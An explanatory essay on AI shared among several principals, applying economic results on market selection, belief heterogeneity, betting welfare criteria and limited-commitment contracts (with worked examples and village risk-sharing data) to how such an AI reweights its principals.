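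De Long and colleagues also argued that a lucky few could raise the wealth of noise traders as a group, even though each one's share eventually falls. Blume and Easley show that this argument holds only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, the noise traders' combined share also falls towards zero. Very large markets may behave differently. A working paper by Massari describes cases where selection goes against traders with correct beliefs, although prices still become accurate.

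Blume and Easley proved their 2006 results for every Pareto-optimal allocation, whether or not a market produced it. Such allocations follow the same likelihood-ratio rule as Critch and Russell's AI, so the results also apply to a shared AI.

### A market that updates like a Bayesian

The simplest case has two traders, Alice and Bob, with logarithmic utility. Each day an event happens with probability 0.6. Alice correctly believes the probability is 0.6, Bob believes it is 0.5, and each starts with half the wealth. They can buy one security that pays a dollar if the event happens and another that pays a dollar if it doesn't.

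A trader with logarithmic utility divides the money they invest in proportion to their own probabilities, whatever the prices, so Alice puts 60% on the event and Bob puts 50%. The price of the first security is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, or 0.55. Each trader's new share is their old share times the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the price of the security that paid out. Alice's share becomes 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or 54.5%, if the event happens, and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.45, or 44.4%, if it doesn't.

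Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner". As in the previous section, the shares follow Bayes' rule, so the price is the forecast of someone who is unsure whether Alice's theory or Bob's is correct and has updated on all the results so far.

But a Bayesian can only choose among the theories on offer. Suppose Alice believes 0.7 instead, so that both traders are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. With equal wealth, the price is 0.6, which is correct. By the measure that determines growth, however, Bob's 0.5 is slightly closer to the truth than Alice's 0.7. Wealth drifts to him, reaching a ratio of 100 to 1 after about 1,900 days, and the price drifts to 0.5, so selection makes the market less accurate than it was at the start. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that prices can still be more accurate than the best trader if traders also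 learn from prices, even naively.

If two traders' beliefs are equally far from the truth, neither permanently ends up with all the wealth. When the true probability of an event is 0.5 and the traders believe it is 0.4 and 0.6, each observation multiplies or divides the ratio of their wealth by 1.5, with equal chances. Each trader's share will keep swinging between nearly everything and almost nothing forever.

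### The survival index

Blume and Easley's general result also covers traders who differ in patience. A trader's *discount factor*, β, is the value they place on utility one period from now, relative to the same utility today. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the previous section used to compare Alice's beliefs with Bob's, can also measure how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. If p(s) is the true probability of outcome s and p_i(s) is trader i's, this distance is

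D_i = Σ p(s) · log(p(s) / p_i(s)), summed over all outcomes s.

The *survival index* is

log β_i − D_i.

Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the group *vanishes*, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

The proof extends Borch's condition from the previous section over time. In an efficient plan, at every date t, the product

w_i · β_i^t · P_i(history) · (marginal utility of trader i)

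is the same for every trader. If Alice's index is higher than Bob's, the first three factors shrink more slowly for her, so Bob's marginal utility must grow without limit relative to hers. Hers cannot fall to zero, because there is only so much to consume. His must therefore rise without limit, which happens only as his consumption approaches zero.

This comparison does not depend on the shape of the utility functions or on the initial weights. If Bob started with 99 times Alice's weight in the first example, her weight would take about 228 observations on average to match his, and would then grow past it as before.

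A trader needs the highest index to survive, but having it is not always enough. Blume and Easley show that when several traders tie for the highest index and there are at least four possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' can still vanish, because whatever happens, one of the others predicted it better.

### How long it takes

When two principals are equally patient, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes on average by the difference between their distances from the truth. For a ratio of 100 to 1, this logarithm is 4.6. In the table, Alice is always exactly right and the weights start equal.

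| True probability, and Alice's belief | Bob's belief | Alice's average gain per observation | Observations for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 229 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.0002 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 3,300 |

Small errors reduce a principal's weight very slowly, because the distance grows roughly with the square of the error. Making Bob's error a tenth as large makes the process take about a hundred times as long. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) derives the same relationship for markets. A slightly mistaken trader competing against an accurate one can expect to keep at least half the wealth for a time at most proportional to one over the square of the error.

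These are averages, and luck can easily outweigh a small difference in accuracy. In the second row, Bob has a 37% chance of being ahead after 10 observations and still about a 7% chance after 229.

Bob does much better if he admits he is unsure. Suppose he starts by treating every possible probability as equally likely and learns from the results. If 600 of the first 1,000 observations are positive, Alice's weight is about 26 times his. If he had insisted on 0.5, her weight would be more than 500 million times his. He still loses ground because he had to learn what she already knew. In general, Blume and Easley find that learners who have more unknown quantities to estimate vanish against those who have fewer, even if all of them eventually learn the truth.

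Learning can also fail. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian who considers a finite list of theories does very well if the true one is on the list. If every theory on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian eventually loses to any *no-regret learner*, a trader who needs no list of theories and whose average results approach those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A Bayesian who randomly gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight also fails to settle on the truth, even if these errors average zero.

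Recovery can also be slow when the world changes. If the true probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5 after 229 observations, Bob becomes right, but he needs about 226 more to recover from a ratio of 100 to 1. Easley and colleagues propose adding a small, shrinking amount to the probability of every theory after each update, so that none becomes too unlikely to recover quickly. Principals of a shared AI could get similar protection if their priors allowed for such changes in the world.

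In financial markets, weight may shift toward investors with more accurate beliefs too slowly to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate, and finds that selection among investors with identical preferences is "excessively slow" under realistic assumptions. A formula in QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* shows why. If an investor has a fixed wrong belief about growth, the logarithm of their weight falls each year by half the square of their error, with the error measured in standard deviations of annual growth. Suppose growth typically varies by 3 percentage points a year and an investor overestimates its average by half a point. If that investor and an accurate one start with equal weights, the accurate investor's weight takes about 330 years to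 become 100 times the other's.

### When the best predictor does not win

Blume and Easley (2010) state in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that the hypothesis holds if markets are complete, everyone has the same discount factor and total consumption stays within limits. If any of these conditions fails, a worse predictor can win.

A principal's patience can make up for less accurate beliefs. In the example with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5, Alice's accuracy gives her an advantage of 0.020 per period. If her discount factor is 0.95 and Bob's is above about 0.969, his index is higher and she vanishes. The same would happen with a shared AI, but not through the priority weights, which respond only to predictions. Alice discounts later years more heavily than Bob does, so an efficient policy serves her early and Bob late.

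When total resources grow, the shape of the utility functions matters again. Blume and Easley consider utilities of the form c^δ/δ, where c is consumption and δ is less than 1 (δ = 0 is logarithmic utility). If resources grow at a rate g, the survival index gains a term δ · g. Suppose they grow by 2% per period, Bob's utility is logarithmic and Alice's δ is −2. Her index falls by 0.04 relative to his, twice what she gains from being right, so Bob eventually gets nearly all the consumption. Extra consumption adds little to Alice's utility once she is rich, so an efficient plan gives her more now and Bob more later. The computing power behind a shared AI could grow much faster than 2% a year, which would strengthen this effect.

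Incomplete markets can prevent accurate traders from profiting from what they know. In an example from Blume and Easley, Alice and Bob can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period, but Bob believes it triples. His optimism leads him to save more than Alice, and she has no security that would let her bet against him. Her share of their combined wealth falls from a half at date 1 to 2.5% at date 10. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, Coury and Sciubba (2009) prove more generally that without a full set of securities, impatient traders with beliefs far from the truth can survive and affect prices.

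An AI that follows a Pareto-optimal policy avoids this problem because its policy can depend on everything it observes. But the principals might agree to restrict that policy, for example by fixing each principal's hours with the AI in advance. A principal would then gain nothing by predicting accurately.

The theory also assumes that the same traders stay forever. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) studies an economy where people die and new ones enter. Those with the most accurate beliefs die before they have time to profit from them, so prices reflect the views of rich people who were right in the past. Similarly, a consortium that keeps admitting members with fresh weights could end up favoring members who were right in the past over those whose beliefs are most accurate now.

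Finally, people may not maximise expected utility in the way standard models assume, where a single number determines both how much they dislike risk and how reluctant they are to shift consumption between dates. *Recursive preferences* let the two vary independently. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that less accurate traders can then dominate more accurate ones, or coexist with them, under a broad range of plausible assumptions. Optimists hold more risky assets and earn the extra return that compensates for risk. They may also save more, because they expect high returns.

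QuantEcon's formulas indicate the size of this effect. If risk aversion is 5, elasticity (a measure of how readily people shift consumption over time) is 1.5, and growth varies by 3 percentage points a year, someone who overestimates average growth by 0.3 points eventually drives out someone who estimates it correctly. If the error is 0.75 points, both survive. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes expected utility, so it does not cover principals with these preferences.

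*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) treats trading strategies as populations that grow when they do better than average, a rule known as replicator dynamics. Whether less rational traders persist in this model depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's returns, and on the frictions each type faces. Blume and Easley had earlier criticised models that use this rule because they saw little reason to think markets follow it.

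### How a shared AI differs from a market

Traders in these models can lose almost everything, but an efficient plan always leaves each of them a little, because economists assume that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption may not hold for the principals of a shared AI, so one of them could end up with nothing.

With Alice and Bob's research machine, Alice's utility is the square root of her hours, which rises steeply from zero. She would therefore still get about 13 minutes of the year even if Bob's weight were 100 times hers. Bob's utility is his share of the hours, so he gets nothing once her weight is twice his. If she correctly gives events a probability of 0.6 while he says 0.5, her weight reaches twice his after about 34 observations at the average rate, compared with 229 to reach 100 times his.

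When the AI faces an all-or-nothing choice, a principal can lose their whole share in a single step. In the cake example, the robot splits the cake evenly until one person's weight passes two thirds, then gives that person all of it. Suppose Alice's weight is 0.65 and an event occurs that she had given a probability of 0.6 and Bob 0.5. Her weight rises to 0.69, and Bob's portion drops from half the cake to none. His weight could recover if his later predictions were better, but too late to help him if the decision were permanent, such as where to build a data centre.

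An AI may also see too few informative events for the more accurate principal to gain most of the weight, because some of the most important disagreements are about events that rarely happen. Suppose Alice correctly puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 each month, and Bob puts it at 1 in 10,000. By the last row of the table, her weight would take about 270 years to reach 100 times his. There is an 89% chance that no accident happens in the first ten years, in which case Bob's weight will have grown every month even though his estimate is wrong. The first accident would then multiply the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by ten, but only after the harm had occurred.

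## Should a shared AI settle its principals' bets?

Alice and Bob both consent to their bet on the colour of the cake, and each expects 27 units from it instead of the 20 from an even split. An AI that insisted on halving the cake would therefore follow a policy that both think is worse. Critch and Russell also expect contracts between parties with different beliefs to settle bets implicitly anyway, and suggest that doing so openly could make the contracts more attractive to both sides. If a ban on betting drove two states to build separate systems, both might lose far more than they could lose on the bet.

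Part of the objection is that, whatever the cake's colour, the bet gives one person a whole cake worth 30, when two halves would have been worth 40 in total. Comparing these totals assumes that a unit of Alice's utility matters as much as a unit of Bob's. Another part doesn't need this assumption. If red and green are in fact equally likely, the bet is worth 15 on average to each of them, and each would have done better with half the cake.

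More generally, if the true chance of red is q, the bet is worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. Both do worse than with an even split when q is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range one gains and the other loses, so they never both gain.

The bet is wasteful even if Alice is exactly right. With a 90% chance of red, it is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A lottery that ignored the colour, giving her the whole cake 70% of the time and splitting it equally otherwise, would be worth 27 to her and 6 to him. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this for markets where traders dislike risk. If two traders disagree about the probability of any possible history, no plan that gives both of them something can be Pareto-optimal both by their own beliefs and by the true probabilities, whatever those are. This is because a plan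 that is efficient by any single set of probabilities keeps the ratio of the priority weights fixed, while settling bets changes it.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Economists usually treat a voluntary exchange as good for both sides, because they see no grounds for correcting anyone's tastes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, question whether beliefs deserve the same deference. In one of their examples, two people swap an apple for a banana because one prefers apples and the other bananas. In another, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and each stakes a dollar. The two exchanges have the same mathematical form, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, whereas a difference in taste doesn't require either person to be mistaken.

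This distinction depends on what probabilities are. Some decision theorists regard them as only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices. On that view, a probability cannot be mistaken, and the bet is as good as the fruit swap. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reply that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise one another's, but rarely do either with tastes.

Mongin (2015) named the problem in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper written in 1997. *Spurious unanimity* is agreement on a choice for conflicting reasons. Blume and colleagues illustrate it with a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Half the town thinks that renovating the mall will bring crowds of tourists, who will bring business and tax revenue. The other half thinks it will make the centre more pleasant without bringing crowds. Everyone supports the plan, yet after enough public debate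 everyone also knows that it will disappoint half the town, and they disagree only about which half. If the town had ten groups, each certain of a different result that only it would like, support would still be unanimous and the plan would disappoint nine tenths of the residents. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Mongin argues that anyone who decides for a group needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The reasons have to come from the members, and in these cases the members' reasons contradict each other, so their agreement doesn't oblige the decision-maker to choose the option they agree on. Mongin adds that their agreement doesn't count against that option either, so the case for refusing a bet has to rest on its consequences, such as the lost cake.

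The same paper offers some support to a defender of bet-settling. Mongin separates the Pareto principle, which concerns what people prefer, from democratic sovereignty, which concerns what they decide. Alice and Bob own the robot and have signed an agreement about what it will do, which gives it an authority to settle their bet that a planner who had only been told their preferences would lack.

This defence is strongest when the principals bet only what they own. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler find the case for restricting bets most compelling when institutions manage other people's money. They can imagine someone defending an individual's right to bet on an unusual belief, but not a pension fund's right to do so with its members' savings. Most of the principals who might share a powerful AI are firms and states, which would be betting on behalf of shareholders and citizens who may not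 hold the belief.

### Why the AI cannot simply average everything

An obvious compromise is to give the AI one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, both fair to Alice and Bob, and still require it to respect their unanimous choices. The cake shows why this fails. Suppose the AI gives red a probability of q, and scores giving the cake to Alice at a and to Bob at b. Alice and Bob both prefer their bet to its mirror image, which gives Bob a red cake and Alice a green one and is worth only 3 to each of them. The AI's score for the bet exceeds its score for the mirror image by

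(2q − 1) · (a − b).

This is positive only if the AI thinks red is more likely and prefers to give the cake to Alice, or thinks green is more likely and prefers to give it to Bob. An AI that thought the colors equally likely, or had no preference about who gets the cake, would be indifferent between the two policies even though its principals agree on which is better.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved general versions of this result. Suppose the members of a group differ sufficiently in both beliefs and utilities, and the group's ranking must follow expected utility theory. Mongin explains that if the group respects every unanimous strict preference, it must copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. The group cannot satisfy a stronger Pareto rule that also covers members who are indifferent.

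Critch and Russell's AI pairs each principal's utility with that principal's own beliefs, so it can respect every unanimous choice, but it has to settle bets. The alternative is to keep a single set of probabilities and disregard some unanimous choices. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, do this by counting agreement only when the members hold identical beliefs about the events the choice depends on. The group's probabilities and its utilities must then both be weighted combinations of its members'. If both combinations use equal weights, the robot gives red a probability of 50% and scores the bet at 15 and the even split at 20, so it halves the cake.

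Even identical beliefs can be a poor guide, as Mongin shows with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Anyone who draws white will think the other person probably drew black, so the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both people tell an observer the number is probably odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the 2004 rule: the rule can bind a group to a preference that every member would drop after pooling their private information, and a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule would already know enough to pool that information.

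A shared AI is in the observer's position if its principals report to it separately and don't talk to each other. Critch and Russell rule out this case by assuming common knowledge.

Averaging may also conflict with caution. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who suspects that everyone's beliefs are distorted and wants a policy that will work anyway. If agreement counts only for outcomes that everyone values alike, the planner always adopts one person's beliefs instead of averaging them. The planner regards a mixture of several models as a statistical artefact that is less informative than any of them. A different agreement rule allows averaging, but only if people's tastes differ and some of their beliefs overlap. An AI designed to guard against its principals' errors could therefore act on the beliefs of just one of them.

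### Other tests for a good policy

Some economists keep the members' own beliefs and utilities, and change the test for calling one policy better than another. They don't try to give the group a complete ranking.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose *no-betting Pareto dominance*, which has two conditions. Everyone affected must prefer the new policy given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one single belief under which they would all prefer it. The cake bet fails the second condition because Alice gains only if red is more than two-thirds likely, and Bob only if it is less than one-third likely. Every pure bet fails this condition. People who don't enjoy risk give up a sure thing for a gamble only if they expect to gain on average. Under any shared belief, the bettors' average gains add up to zero at most, so they cannot all be positive.

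The test still allows useful deals between people who disagree. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30% but will supply the $1 million for half the profit. Both would still sign if they agreed on 90%, so the deal passes. It is useful because it moves the risk to Barry, who is more willing to bear it.

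One weakness is that the verdict can depend on which events are on the list. Suppose someone adds an event that Alice and Bob both consider impossible, in which the bet would make them both very happy. If they shared a belief that this event was likely, both would want the bet, so the bet now passes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge this and say that users must choose the list with care. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the definition may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on exact probabilities.

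The test also never favours the even split over the bet, since Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) can rank the two because it evaluates everyone's utility by one common belief instead of each person's own. It repeats this for every belief held by someone in the group and every mixture of those beliefs, which for the cake covers every chance of red from 10% to 90%. A policy is better if its total welfare is never lower under these beliefs and is sometimes higher. With equal weights, the even split always wins by 40 to 30. If Alice had more than about 71% of the weight, the bet would win by her beliefs and lose by Bob's, so the criterion would not rank either option above the other.

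Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a $100 bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. To settle it they had to cut the pillow open, and a replacement cost $50. The $100 only changes hands, so the two lose $50 between them whatever either believes about the filling. But suppose Wilson had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, and getting rid of a poisonous pillow was worth $100. The bet would then have been worthwhile by his beliefs and wasteful by Stiglitz's. When their test is inconclusive, as it is here, Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend not intervening.

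They also assume that the planner knows some of the beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they exclude disagreements that come only from different priors, which is the kind Critch and Russell's principals have. Bob could fairly object that nobody has found a mistake in his reasoning. But the bet loses the same amount of cake under his beliefs as under Alice's, so his objection doesn't justify the bet if their utilities count equally.

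### Limits on betting

Blume and colleagues show that a complete ban on betting is hard to defend as good for everyone. Two traders with logarithmic utility share one unit of a good, and one of two states will occur. One trader gives the first state a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. Trade leaves each with 0.6 of the good in the state they think likelier and 0.4 in the other. Forcing an even split would help both of them only if the true probability of the first state were between about 0.45 and 0.55. If the true probability is 0.5, the bet is as bad for each trader as losing 2% of their consumption. If it is 0.6, the bet is as good as a certain 0.51 for the first trader and 0.47 for the second, so a ban would make the first trader, who was right, worse off.

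With the cake, an even split helps both principals over a much wider range of probabilities, from one third to two thirds, because the bet destroys a quarter of the total value. A shared AI therefore has more reason to refuse a bet when the winner would get much less value from the whole prize than the principals would get in total by sharing it.

Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Blume and colleagues compare sets of market rules by their worst results over a range of possible truths and beliefs. One version of their test counts only the result for whoever does worst. In the cake example, with chances of red from 10% to 90%, the bet scores 3 on this test and the even split scores 20.

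| Test | What it compares | Verdict on the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto dominance | Each person's own expectation: 27 or 20 | The bet is better |
| No-betting Pareto dominance | The same, plus one belief that both could share | Neither is better |
| Belief-neutral welfare, equal weights | The total by every belief in the range: 30 or 40 | The even split is better |
| Worst case | The lowest expected utility in the range: 3 or 20 | The even split is better |

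Blume and colleagues then simulated two traders whose incomes vary in opposite directions, so they have reason to insure each other as well as to bet. The traders' beliefs ranged from 45% to 55%, and the true probability from 45% to 50%. Compared with unrestricted markets, allowing only ordinary borrowing and lending improved the worst case by the equivalent of 22% more consumption for life. A borrowing limit improved it by 20%, and a tax on trades by about 14%. When the true probability was 50%, unrestricted markets did better than borrowing and lending alone if all beliefs were between 49% and 51%.

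The borrowing limit caps what a trader can lose, while the tax only slows the losses. A shared AI could have similar restrictions, such as a minimum for each principal's weight or a rule that reduces the effect of each observation. Alice and Bob could also make a smaller bet by having the robot settle the original one with a probability of 25% and otherwise halve the cake. Each would then expect 21.75, and the worst case would rise from 3 to 15.75. But tight limits also block useful insurance. In the simulations, the best borrowing limit was 36% of a year's average income, slightly more than the 33% that traders with identical beliefs would have borrowed.

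### When the AI predicts better than its principals

These tests are for planners who don't know the true probabilities. Blume and colleagues remark that an omniscient planner could use the correct ones, but that such planners are rare. Once a shared AI forecast better than any of its principals, there would be a question of whether it should use its own probabilities, even if it was far from omniscient.

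Suppose Alice and Bob both want only a cure, and the AI has time to test one of three compounds. The table gives the chance that each compound works, according to Alice, Bob and the AI.

| Compound | Alice | Bob | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 70% |

With equal weights, an AI that relies on its principals' beliefs scores the first two compounds at 40% each and the third at 10%, so it tests one of the first two. An AI that relies on its own beliefs tests the third. If its forecasts are accurate, this raises the chance of a cure from 20% to 70%. But Alice and Bob both think it cuts the chance to 10%, and they might not have bought the AI if they had known it would do this.

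Using the AI's beliefs can also lose the consent of the person it would help. If the AI agrees with Alice that the cake is 90% likely to be red, it could replace the bet with the colour-blind lottery described earlier, which by its estimate is just as good for her and twice as good for Bob. Alice would have no objection, but Bob, who still expects a green cake, would think his expected utility had fallen from 27 to 6. Blume and colleagues point out that someone with correct beliefs never expects to lose from a change that truly benefits everyone, so any resistance comes from people who are mistaken. Mistaken principals can still leave the project, though. The principals would also have to trust whoever trained the AI, because a slanted forecast could favour one of them without any change in the weights.

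Keeping to the principals' beliefs preserves their consent, but the AI would then test a compound it expects to fail. That is a major drawback if the disease is serious and the forecasts are good.

The principals can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing in advance to treat the AI's forecasts as evidence. In Critch and Russell's model, each principal can have beliefs about anything the AI might observe, which could include a forecasting system's output. If Alice and Bob both believe that compounds with a 70% forecast work 70% of the time, each will raise their estimate for the third compound to 70% when they see the forecast. The AI then tests it on the basis of their own beliefs. It would still settle bets between them, because their weights would shift according to how well each had predicted the forecast.

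The arrangement works only as far as the principals trust the AI's forecasts, and a long public record of accurate forecasts would give them good reason to. Without one, Alice has no better reason to accept the AI's 70% for the third compound than Bob's 60% for the second.

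## Will a principal whose weight has fallen keep to the agreement?

Alice and Bob may both welcome a bet-settling AI when they sign the agreement, but one of them will like it less after seeing the evidence. In the cake example, each expects 27 units before the colour is known, but the loser gets nothing. Suppose either of them can switch the robot off after seeing the colour, and each would then buy a small cake worth 8 units. The loser will switch it off, so both will end up with 8 units, less than the 20 each would get from an even split.

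Critch and Russell expect openly settled bets to help only if the principals stay willing to uphold the contract afterwards. Their model does not include that choice, because the principals do nothing once the AI starts. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the system.

### What the losing principal expects

Desai and colleagues examined how the losing principal would see the agreement while the AI is running. They returned to their two grid-world runs, in which the agent came to serve whichever principal was right about the ice. From each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations of the world as the losing principal believed it to be, and averaged the reward this principal would receive.

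In the first run the ice was not slippery, so Principal 2 was losing. Its weight fell with each of the first eight moves, but it still expected a high reward. Its expected reward dropped sharply only at frame 9, when the agent turned towards the other goal. In the second run, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed after the first move, because the slip had reduced its weight to zero.

Principal 2 stayed hopeful because, under its own model, it could still regain its weight. It thought each move had a 20% chance of failing, and one failure would have given it all the weight. With five moves left, it would have put its chance of recovery at 67%. Each step towards the other goal left one fewer move that could fail. Principal 1 could not regain any weight once its weight reached zero.

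Principals with less extreme beliefs can also expect to regain weight. Suppose Alice gives a daily event a probability of 0.6, Bob gives it 0.5, and her weight has risen to four times his. Bob expects their weights to be equal again after about 68 more observations. He may be willing to wait if the AI does enough for him until then and makes no irreversible decision in that time.

This holds only while Bob trusts his 0.5. If his prior also gave Alice's theory some probability, he will have moved towards it as the results came in. Their predictions will then be nearly the same, so further observations will hardly change the weights, and he has no reason to expect his old weight back. A principal who updates on the evidence may therefore be more tempted to leave the agreement than one who does not.

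The experiment cannot show when a principal would actually leave, since neither of them had a fallback or any way to withdraw.

### Raising a weight to keep a principal

Economists study agreements that nobody can enforce under the name *limited commitment*. An early example is Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall's 1988 model of a long-term wage contract, in which the worker can quit at any time and earn the market wage, and the employer can replace the worker at that wage. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) studies two people who want to share risk but cannot commit themselves to future payments. The participants in these models agree about the facts, and their weights change because their alternatives change.

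*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives the rule that an efficient agreement follows. Let R be the first participant's weight divided by the second's. Each situation that can arise has a range of values of R at which both participants will stay in the agreement.

- If the previous R is within the range, it stays the same.
- If it is below the range, it rises to the bottom, where the first participant is just willing to stay.
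- If it is above the range, it falls to the top, where the second participant is just willing to stay.

In symbols,

new R = (w_1 + m_1) / (w_2 + m_2),

where m_i is the amount added to participant i's weight to keep them in, and is zero if they would have stayed anyway. The increase carries over into later periods, so a participant who gives something up now can receive part of the compensation later. Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, extend this method to a general class of contracts in which today's choices depend on promises about the future.

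Ligon and colleagues illustrate the rule with two households that have logarithmic utility. The same numbers can describe two firms that pool their chips. Each firm normally brings 100 chips a year but has a 10% chance of losing half of that year's chips. With equal weights, the firms would always split the pool equally. When only one has a loss, the other would get 75 chips but could keep 100 by leaving. It stays only if it values insurance in later years enough, since a firm that leaves can never rejoin.

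The table shows what happens when the weights start equal and one firm has a loss, followed by a normal year. The first column shows how much next year's utility is worth relative to the same utility this year.

| Value of next year | Chips in the year of the loss: lucky firm, unlucky firm | Lucky firm's weight relative to the other's | Chips in the next normal year: lucky firm, unlucky firm |
|---|---|---|---|
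| 0.97 | 75, 75 | 1 | 100, 100 |
| 0.95 | 76.5, 73.5 | 1.04 | 102, 98 |
| 0.90 | 89.7, 60.3 | 1.49 | 101.6, 98.4 |
| 0.85 | 100, 50 | 2 | 100, 100 |

In the second row, the lucky firm keeps its higher weight and gets 102 chips in every normal year until the other firm is the lucky one. This works like a loan that the unlucky firm repays in small instalments. In the third row, the unlucky firm would leave rather than repay that much once it had its own 100 chips again, so the ratio falls from 1.49 to 1.03. Equal sharing can last if the value of next year is above about 0.965, and no sharing is possible below about 0.855. Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* proves that participants who are patient enough always reach full risk-sharing in the long run, while less patient ones never do.

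This rule needs an addition if lotteries make parts of a shared AI's frontier flat, because the weights alone don't identify which point on a flat stretch the AI promised. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* handles this by also recording the result of a lottery at the end of each period. Marimon and Werner (2021) extend the underlying theory to such frontiers.

### A test in three Indian villages

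Ligon and colleagues tested the theory on 106 households in three farming villages in southern India, using six years of records of income and of spending on food and clothing. Farmers there face large risks, and villagers help one another through gifts and informal loans that no court enforces. If villagers shared risk fully, a household's consumption would depend on the village's total and not on its own harvest. Earlier research had found that consumption still depended on the household's own income.

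The researchers treated each household as one party to a contract and the rest of the village as the other. They inferred the household's initial weight from its first-year consumption, then used actual incomes and the updating rule to predict its consumption in later years. The table shows how closely four models' predictions correlated with actual consumption.

| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
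|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Full sharing | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Limited commitment, weights return to their initial values when possible | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Limited commitment, changes in weights persist | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Both versions of limited commitment did better than full sharing in every village. The gap between the two versions is small, so the correlations only weakly support the idea that changes in weights persist.

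The model could not match both the villages' inequality and the response of consumption to income. When Ligon and colleagues fitted it to changes in consumption, it predicted that a household's share of consumption would move by about 13% of any change in its share of income. The actual figures were 12% and 13% in two villages but 28% in Aurepalle. It also predicted more inequality than the villages had. Fitting the model to levels of consumption improved the predictions of inequality, but then predicted consumption hardly responded to income. The researchers also had to ignore saving, although recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption.

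*Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds another problem with the model. The participant who threatens to leave is usually one who has just done well, so the model predicts that in a group as large as a village, consumption will respond more to gains in income than to losses. The data do not show this. The model fits better if households share risk in much smaller groups, and it also predicts that such groups will form when subgroups can break away.

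### When beliefs and alternatives both change

Limited commitment raises a principal's weight when leaving becomes more attractive to them, regardless of how well they predicted. Bet-settling raises the weight of whoever predicted better, even if they have nowhere else to go. In the villages, the person most likely to leave is someone who has just had a good harvest, whereas in a bet it is the loser.

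Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, combine the two in a model of traders who disagree about the economy and can always go back to living on their own incomes. The weights change in two steps:

1. Update each weight by the probability that the trader gave to what happened, as Critch and Russell's AI does.
2. If this puts a trader below the lowest weight at which they would stay, raise it to that level.

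Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Bob will leave if his weight falls below 30%. Alice gives a new law an 80% chance of passing and Bob gives it 20%. If it passes, Bob's weight would normally fall to 20%, but the second step stops it at 30%. If Bob then wins an equally large bet, his weight rises to 63%. Without the minimum, the two bets would have cancelled out, leaving him at 50%. Keeping Bob in the agreement therefore takes away some of the weight Alice won, even after his own weight has risen back above 30%.

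A trader with inaccurate beliefs never loses everything in this model, so the market selection hypothesis fails. Beker and Espino also report that, for a large class of differing beliefs, no fully Pareto-optimal agreement between two traders can keep both from leaving, because settling every bet in full would sooner or later make one of them worse off than on their own.

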